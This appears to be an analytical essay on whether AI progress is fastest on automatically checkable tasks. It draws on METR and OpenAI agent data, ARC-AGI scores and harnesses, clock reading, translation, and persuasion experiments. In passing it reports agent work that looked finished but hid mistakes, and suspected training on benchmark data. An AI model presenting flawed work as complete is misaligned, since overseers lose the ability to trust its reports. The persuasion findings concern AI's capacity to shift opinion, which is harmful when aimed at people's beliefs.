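In its original 2025 paper on time horizons, METR rated tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how closely they resembled real work with unclear goals and missing information. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. However, METR scored those tasks automatically, so even the messiest had a result that a program could check.

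OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the company's agents on real internal research tasks. It estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

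That is compatible with the four-month doubling on METR's tests, but it doesn't confirm it. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Agents' ability to occasionally complete longer tasks may be improving faster than their reliability.

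OpenAI also broke its results down by type of work, and the order fits poorly with the claim about verifiability. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did better at communication than at building infrastructure, even though a computer can test infrastructure code far more easily than it can judge whether a report communicates well.

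Three things could explain this order. The infrastructure tasks may have been longer or harder. Standards may also have differed, since code that crashes has plainly failed while a mediocre summary may pass. Models were also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which would give them a high starting level in communication regardless of how easy it is to check. None of these explanations implies that models are good at judgement. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents still struggled to plan experiments, and work that looked finished often contained mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

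Other estimates of AI's pace come mostly from checkable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that are also scored automatically. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of problem, though it had too little early data to be sure. If so, automatic scoring speeds up progress only once developers use it in training.

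METR's study of Anthropic has the same limitation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so the finding doesn't show that models' judgement was improving twice as fast. Outsiders also can't check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

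### Ord's dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the company's models were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. It treats the skills that the company tracks as rising together. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, disputed that the skills rise together the same month. He guesses that performance on tasks without a checker follows a different curve and levels off lower.

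Much of Anthropic's evidence comes from tasks with a checker. On CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The blogger desty points to a third result, in which models had to make an experiment run faster, a task that can be scored with a clock. Within a year their speed-up rose from 3 times to 52 times, while a skilled person achieves about 4 times.

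One of Anthropic's measures tests judgement by comparing the model's choice of what to do next in real research sessions with the human researcher's. desty reports that the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic notes that it used only moments when the person's choice had obvious room for improvement, so the model would probably win less often across a whole project. But if Anthropic selected the moments the same way both times, the selection cannot explain the rise.

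This is some evidence that judgement is improving, but Ord's view and the other view both predict improvement at first. They differ about what happens later. The table shows two invented skills that start at 10 points out of 100 and improve equally fast at the beginning, with one heading for 100 and the other for 50.

| Years from the start | Skill with a plateau at 100 | Skill with a plateau at 50 |
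|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 23 | 22 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | 69 | 44 |
| 4 | 86 | 48 |

After a year the scores differ by about one point, which any realistic measurement error would hide. METR avoids fitting curves with a plateau to its own data for a similar reason. When only the early part of such a curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different plateaus. Two readings five months apart are therefore not enough to decide between Ord and Anthropic.

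Choosing the next step in an experiment is also only a small part of taste. A person had already chosen the question and set up the project, and the model had to improve on one decision. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin about mistakes in forecasting AI, Ord criticises people who treat AI research as if it were programming or hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Greenblatt's system worked much like this on its research task and gained only days of progress. If Anthropic is right, models will soon also choose good questions, and METR's staff will start to find some of the models' evaluations useful. If Ord is right, models will keep getting better at carrying out research while people go on choosing most of its direction.

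Even a visible plateau in a model's score could come from the judges' errors. If the people or models comparing two research steps recognise the better one only 80% of the time, a model that always chose the better step would win only 80% of the comparisons. Its score would stop rising there, and so would any training signal based on those verdicts.

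## Visual puzzles, clocks and other checkable tasks that stayed hard

AI was slow to master some tasks that a program can check in an instant, which counts against the claim that it masters easily checked tasks first. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best models misread most of the clocks in a test that people found easy. Research judgement fits the claim better, because it is hard to check and AI has been slow to learn it.

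### One puzzle, step by step

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test how well a system learns something new. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond what a small child has, such as what an object is. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format, which works as follows in an invented example:

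1. The solver sees a few demonstrations, typically three. Each has an input grid of coloured cells and the matching output grid. Here every input shows several blue shapes, and in the output one of them has turned red.
2. The solver looks for a rule that fits every demonstration. The red shape is the largest in the first two but not in the third. In all three, it is the only shape with a hole.
3. The solver receives a new input and has to produce the whole output grid, with the right shape in red.
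4. A program compares this grid with the answer. A single wrong cell makes it wrong, and the solver gets two attempts.

The solver can also test a rule against the demonstrations before answering. These puzzles are therefore easy to check both in training and while solving them, and Greenblatt expects AI to do best on such tasks.

### The scores since 2019

Language models nevertheless did badly at ARC-AGI-1 for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% without a language model, by trying combinations of hand-written operations. According to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

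Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, have since released two harder versions. The table shows how scores rose on each.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
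| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules involve more steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 one version of o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which is low enough to be noise. The model and the checking method were the same, so the checking method cannot explain the difference.

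ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten untrained people finished on their first try.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs:

score for a level = (moves in the human baseline / moves by the model)²

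Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that finishes every level with five times as many moves as the baseline scores 4%, and one that needs 1.26 times as many scores 63%. A model can therefore finish every level and still score low, and part of a steep rise in scores may come from using fewer moves. Revisions to the scoring rules have had a smaller effect. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the best score at launch as 0.37%, which became 0.50%, for a different model, after the foundation revised the rules.

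### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 99.9% and 62.7% for Astra, and OpenAI advertised the higher one. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model keep only the notes it writes down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. Astra's preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the earlier part of a long game. The 99.9% therefore measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory system. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

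Memory makes a large difference because the player has to learn the rules while playing. OpenAI had already shown this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

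In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings of this kind and objects only to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The 99.9% is a legitimate result, but the 62.7% is the one to compare with other models' scores on the Standard harness. Some of the low scores in early 2026 were evidently due to poor memory as well as poor reasoning.

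### Reading a clock

Reading a clock has all five properties on Wei's list. Everyone agrees on the right answer, a program can check millions of answers quickly and without error, and it can give partial credit based on how many minutes off an answer is.

ClockBench tests models on 180 pictures of analogue clocks, 37 of which show impossible times. In the first results, reported by The Decoder, people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is no better than guessing.

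Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that the best model scored 50.1%. People scored 90.1%, according to R&D World. Halfbuilt (2026) identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and reports that Anthropic's Claude scored only 8.9%, so scores varied widely even among leading companies' models.

Newer models may read clocks better. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, alongside a program called ItsAboutTime, to read the time on computer-generated clocks. The researchers presumably expected these models to succeed, but that is weaker evidence than a ClockBench score.

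### Whether to drive to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread online because so many models got it wrong: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. R&D World reports that the company Opper put the question to 53 models once each, and 42 said to walk, which is worse than random guessing.

The models had the relevant knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with these instructions alone, but in at most 30% when they were part of a long prompt like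 those companies use in their products.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026), by Yubo Li and colleagues, looks at how seven models reach their answers. Six of them preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a similar question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. All seven models became more willing to walk as the distance shrank, much as they did for the coffee shop, whereas a model that understood the problem would recommend driving at any distance. Mentioning the car only shifted their preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount.

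The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving in all six wordings, but its preference followed the same pattern. It got the right answer because the shift was large enough, and apparently not because it inferred that the car must be present. A checker that graded only the answer would still have rewarded it.

According to *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), leading models still frequently answered "walk" in September 2026. Even if they now answer correctly, that would be poor evidence of better common sense, because a developer can easily add one famous question to the training data.

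### Finishing a long job on a computer

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer, and a script checks the final state to determine whether the agent succeeded (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The tasks are therefore resettable and rewardable, as Karpathy requires.

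AI learned these tasks fairly quickly. *OSUniverse* (2025) lists 38.1% as the best reported score in May 2025. By September 2026, *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes, several developers were claiming better-than-human scores on a corrected version of the tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced longer tasks, which take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 before. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them. Length alone could account for most of the fall. If every step has the same chance of success and any mistake fails the task, an agent that completes 20.6% of 250-step tasks gets 99.4% of steps right and would complete about 83% of 30-step tasks.

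A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 70.57% on OSWorld 2.0. It is unclear whether this figure includes partial credit, so it may not be comparable to the 20.6%. Another Anthropic model graded some of the tasks, so a script evidently cannot check everything in the longer version.

### Four possible reasons for the delay

A model cannot learn from practice if it never succeeds. This may have held models back on ARC-AGI-3, whose designers generally rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would include no successes 99.9% of the time, much as in Montezuma's Revenge. But the first level of each game is deliberately easy, so a model can earn some reward there.

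This reason doesn't work for clocks. If a model has a 13.3% chance of reading any given clock correctly, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will include a success. In practice, clocks vary in difficulty, and 61.7% of those in the first test weren't read correctly by any model, but training could still reward answers according to the size of their error. The reason doesn't work for the car wash either, because a developer could use Jo's instructions to produce plenty of right answers to train on.

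Weak perception is a better explanation for the clocks. If a model has misread the position of the hands, thinking longer is of little use, and more reasoning did not help these models. It may even have hurt. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version trained to reason at length.

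Perception explains much less of the delay on ARC. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game by itself and 97.1% with a strategy that researchers had built into its harness, so it must have been able to perceive the game well enough to play it. It still scored 0% on another game with the same harness, so the strategy did not carry over. The car-wash question involves no picture.

The ARC tests were also hard because their designers made the puzzles differ from anything in the training data. For ARC-AGI-3, they wrote programs that solved the games. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, they considered the games too similar. This protects against memorisation, which had helped models on many other tests. Clocks, by contrast, are ordinary objects. The car-wash question is also about everyday life, but people rarely write that a car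 has to be at the car wash and often advise walking short distances.

That leaves the possibility that no developer had trained for the task. This explanation fits the clocks well. A program can draw any number of clocks and record the time each one shows, and *Lost in Time* (2025) describes researchers doing so by 2022. General models still read clocks badly three years later, perhaps because reading clocks earns a company little money. But outsiders rarely know what developers trained on, so the explanation is hard to confirm. It is also weak for the long computer tasks, since developers were working hard on computer use by 2026 and had made rapid progress on shorter tasks.

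### What the successful models had trained on

Scores on ARC rose quickly once developers focused on it. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 went from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, and the best on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six. These gains fit the claim that AI improves quickly on checkable tasks. But the timing doesn't fit the claim that ease of verification predicts which tasks AI masters first, because o1 was already good at competition mathematics in 2024, when models still failed most puzzles that take people 30 seconds.

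There is good evidence that training on ARC puzzles works. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small 4-billion-parameter model, using synthetic puzzles and further training on each test puzzle's demonstrations. A network with only 7 million parameters, trained for such puzzles and little else, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Both had far less general ability than o3, which had scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 a few months before the competition ended.

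The large developers have disclosed less. OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4.5 on them, but says it did not train it specifically for ARC-AGI-2, on which the model scored 37.6%. Because the two tests share a format, training on the first probably helped with the second.

Google's Gemini 3 showed a different sign of having trained on ARC data. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model used these colour names in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. Chollet and colleagues conclude that it had seen a lot of ARC data. They suspect that models now do well partly because developers trained them, accidentally or intentionally, on large numbers of similar puzzles, but they can't say how much this contributed. A developer could have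 a model invent and solve puzzles, use a checker to discard the wrong solutions, and train the model on the rest, repeating the process millions of times.

The evidence about what caused Opus 5's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 is mostly indirect. Anthropic has not explained the jump, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game could be an isolated case, since the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made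 broader gains, though far smaller ones.

Alternatively, models may simply have become more capable in general and needed no special training for ARC. Kamradt leans this way on Astra, which he calls "a meaningful step change" in solving new environments. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, so training on the public games should not help much. Sol's score nearly tripled without further training, so it already had abilities that the Standard harness had concealed. Astra also made large gains on other difficult tests at the same time. OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms, as combining years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Settling the question would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with ARC-like games and one without, which only the developers could produce.

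If AI learned to solve ARC puzzles through general ability, checkable tasks may still have helped, because developers had trained these models heavily on mathematics and code. But then the checks that mattered were on mathematics and code, and the ease of marking an ARC grid had little to do with the timing. If targeted training was responsible, the timing depended on when developers decided to aim at ARC. In either case, someone who knew in 2019 only that these puzzles were trivial to mark could not have predicted a five-year wait.

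## Translation, conversation and persuasion, learned from human text

Clocks and ARC puzzles are easy to check, but AI was slow to master them. By contrast, language models became good at translation, conversation and persuasion before they could do competition mathematics, even though no program can reliably check whether a translation is faithful or an argument convincing. In 2020 people could barely tell news articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, from articles by journalists. A year later Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same model on competition problems that had an answer key, and it solved about 5%.

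### How prediction teaches a skill

GPT-3's training consisted only of pretraining. After each guess at the next word, the training procedure computes a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

Suppose a web page contains the French sentence "Il pleut depuis trois jours" followed by its English translation, and the model has read as far as "It has been". Many English words could come next, such as "closed" or "snowing", but the French sentence shows that the next word is "raining". If the model gives "raining" a probability of 5%, the penalty is 3.0, and at 80% it is only 0.2. Training therefore adjusts the model to use the French, and over millions of such passages it learns to translate, without anyone having to label the passages as translations or judge their quality.

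Other skills come from text in the same way. People on internet forums often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short summary, so a model that predicts these endings well has learned something about summarising. It learns to reply from pages of questions and answers, and it learns which points answer which objections from arguments between people. It also learns that careful writing tends to stay careful, so a user can get better text by starting with a good example, although its training never ranked good writing above bad.

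Human judgement still shapes the training data, because editors reject weak manuscripts and developers filter out junk web pages, but nobody has to judge the model's own attempts. Training on human text also works when the model's pass rate is zero, since a model that has never produced a correct translation can still learn from one that a person wrote.

### News articles, summaries, medical replies and poems

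Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 by showing it three news articles and asking it to write a fourth from its title and subtitle. The articles were about 200 words long. Readers correctly judged whether a person or the model had written an article 76% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 52% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), people reached only about 55% in a similar test even after receiving instructions and examples, though they did better on longer passages.

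Readers were judging whether the text looked like journalism, which is a low standard for writing news. That resemblance is what a model learns most directly from predicting text. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so it made up details, and Brown and colleagues note that factual errors could reveal that a machine wrote an article.

Also in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a model that had learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate people, 43% of the time, so imitation alone had come fairly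 close to the human summaries.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had similar preference training. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with a doctor's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals compared the replies without knowing who had written them, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of comparisons. They rated 79% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote 52 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote 211, so the result is weak evidence of how well a doctor with enough time would have done.

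In a study published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 to imitate ten famous English-language poets and showed its poems to 1,634 people alongside the poets' own. The readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or the AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to take the AI poems for human ones. Other readers, who weren't told the source, rated the AI poems higher on average. Most of these readers were not experts in poetry, and Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems partly because those poems were easier to understand.

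### Fiction judged by trained writers

Experts are harder to please. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The 28 writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

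When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. This extra training was more imitation, with no reward for good writing, and the models improved because it gave them better examples for the task.

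The task favoured this method, since reading all of an author's books directly helps anyone who has to imitate that author. Short passages also don't test whether a model can plan a novel. But the experiment shows that the experts' initial preference for human writing wasn't due to a limit on what models can learn by imitation.

### Languages with plenty of text and languages with little

Translation is a better test of whether the supply of text or the ease of checking matters more. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so no answer key can list them all, and even professionals disagree about quality. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Automatic scores are also unreliable. *Findings of the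 WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranked first by automatic scores for all but one language pair, but well below the best by human judgment.

Checking a translation requires someone who reads both languages, and such a person can judge a Khmer sentence about as easily as a French one. Translation quality should therefore be similar across languages if it depends on ease of checking, but much lower for languages with little published text if it depends on the amount of text.

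Language models seem to translate worse when they have learned from less text in a language. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples of each. Developers rarely disclose how much text they used in each language, so Qian and Scherrer estimated it from the share of a model's vocabulary of word fragments that the language uses. For Arabic in one model, this was 2,469 fragments out of 151,669, or 1.6%. The share was especially low for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew, and translation quality dropped for pairs with those languages. In nearly every model, the share was clearly correlated with translation quality. The amount of text isn't the only influence, since the models also translated worse between Chinese and French than between French and Italian, which are more alike.

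Tencent's results from November 2026 show where the gap remains. Two model graders compared each translation with a human one, and the scores, from 0 to 100, are averages of their marks.

| Model | English and 31 better-resourced languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31B version | 93.2 | 85.8 |
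| Gemma 4, E2B version | 84.9 | 59.1 |
| Hy-MT2-7B | 90.0 | 38.8 |
| Hy-MT3-7B | 93.6 | 90.4 |

The best models now translate lower-resource languages almost as well as higher-resource ones, while Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, does far worse with them. On a deliberately difficult set of texts to translate between Chinese and English, Gemma 4 E2B scored 69.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3. On a set between Mandarin and five other languages, including Tibetan and Uyghur, Gemma 4 E2B scored 26.8 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1.

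The last two rows of the table compare successive Tencent models of the same size. Hy-MT2 covered 38 languages and Hy-MT3 covers 102. When Tencent added the missing languages, the score on the lower-resource group rose by more than 50 points, though translations in those languages were no easier for people to check. Other changes to the training may have contributed to the gain. The test sentences have also been public since 2022, so some models may have been trained on them.

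In practice, translations are harder to check in some languages than in others. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between annotators is too low to support even tentative conclusions, particularly for languages with little text. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compares a model grader's ratings with those of native speakers. The correlation was above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, but somewhat lower for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Scarce text may therefore hold back translation both by giving models less to learn from and by making them worse graders.

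A comparison within a single language avoids much of this problem. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) finds that models often understand a language with little text fairly well but still can't write it. The supply of text explains this difference, because a model translating into English can draw on the enormous amount of English it has read. Ease of checking doesn't explain it, since the same bilingual person can check a translation from Khmer into English and one from English into Khmer.

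Practice on checkable tasks may still help with translation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 76.9 on the Mandarin set with Tibetan and Uyghur when it answered directly and 90.9 when it reasoned first. Developers teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so some of that skill may have carried over to translation.

### Whether imitation stops at human level

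A defender of the verifiability claim can accept all this and still argue that imitation only gets a model to about human level. Training on prediction rewards a model for writing what people would write, mistakes included, so a perfect predictor of human translators would translate as they do. To do better, the model would need a reward that ranks some attempts above others. Stiennon's summarization results fit this argument, since the model trained only by imitation lost to the human summaries more often than it won.

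Imitating many people can produce better results than any one of them achieves. Suppose translators get an idiom right 60% of the time and otherwise make one of ten different mistakes, each 4% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies will also be right 60% of the time if it picks translations in proportion to them, but it will be right every time if it always picks the most common one. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect in chess by training a model only on games by players rated up to 1,000. It played at about 1,500 when it strongly favoured its most probable moves. This works only when people's mistakes differ. If 60% of translators misread the idiom in the same way, a model that picks the most common translation will always get it wrong.

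Professional translators are no longer a reliable upper limit on translation quality either. In the tests by Kocmi and colleagues, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Those results can't show whether imitating human text was enough, because developers had also trained the leading models in other ways.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

We can test the argument on persuasion by comparing AI with the best human persuaders available. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted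 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

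The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

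Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They told the models to persuade by supplying information in the policy discussions, and for the donations they told them to explain what a gift would achieve. They didn't train the models to persuade, but the developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve the models' answers in general, so the study isn't a test of imitation alone.

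The AI's advantage came from speed and length. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and groups that made more claims changed more minds.

The result partly supports the idea of a ceiling, since the AI's short messages were only about as persuasive as those of the best people. But a forecaster who expected imitation to stop at human level would still have been wrong about who wins, because a model that writes as persuasively as an expert can write five times as much in a fraction of the time without any further reward.

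In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that additional training for persuasion, in some cases with a reward model, made models up to 51% more persuasive.

### Judging at a glance

Another reply is that these tasks were always easy to check. A reader can tell at a glance whether a sentence makes sense, just as a viewer can tell whether a picture looks like a cat. Wei's website example relies on a similar quick judgment. Such judgments can also be useful in training, as Stiennon and colleagues showed when they turned human comparisons of summaries into a reward.

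These verdicts can't explain how GPT-3 learned to write, however, because it did so before anyone had judged its output. They are also often a poor measure of what matters. Before the extra training in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, ordinary readers already preferred the AI passages, while experts strongly preferred the human ones. In the persuasion experiments, how much participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). Their changes of opinion right after the conversation were also a poor guide to lasting effects. Among people questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

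If a quick impression is enough to make a task verifiable, then "verifiable" no longer requires objective truth or low noise, two of the properties on Wei's list. Business plans and research ideas would also count, since people form quick opinions of those too, and a defender could make the claim fit almost any result. Counting the next-word comparison in pretraining as a check would broaden the definition further. Every task that people have written about at length would be verifiable, and the claim would really be about how much text is available.

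It is more useful to separate qualities a reader can judge at a glance, such as fluency, from those that take work to check, such as accuracy. The claim then predicts that models will write fluently before they write accurately, which matches GPT-3's convincing but partly invented news. It is a worse predictor for languages with little text. Native speakers of any language can spot a garbled sentence at once, yet models wrote fluent English years before they could write many smaller languages.

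## Medical answers and written reports, graded by rubrics and models

Most readers can tell whether medical advice is clearly written, but it takes medical training to tell whether it is accurate, complete and safe. Research reports are slow to check because someone has to look up the sources to see whether they support the conclusions. But an expert can list in advance what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and a model can then grade any number of attempts against that list. If the grades are good enough to train on, developers can make a hard-to-check task checkable, and a forecast based on which tasks are checkable today may soon be out of date.

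### Marking one medical answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rubric for a question about a man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The task is to say how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150.

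Each criterion in the rubric has a weight. A model grader reads an answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

The table applies five of the criteria, slightly simplified, to two invented answers. One correctly calculates a dose of 780 units and recommends giving the full amount. The other recommends 150 units and explains why to start low, but shows no calculation.

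| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 5 | no | yes |
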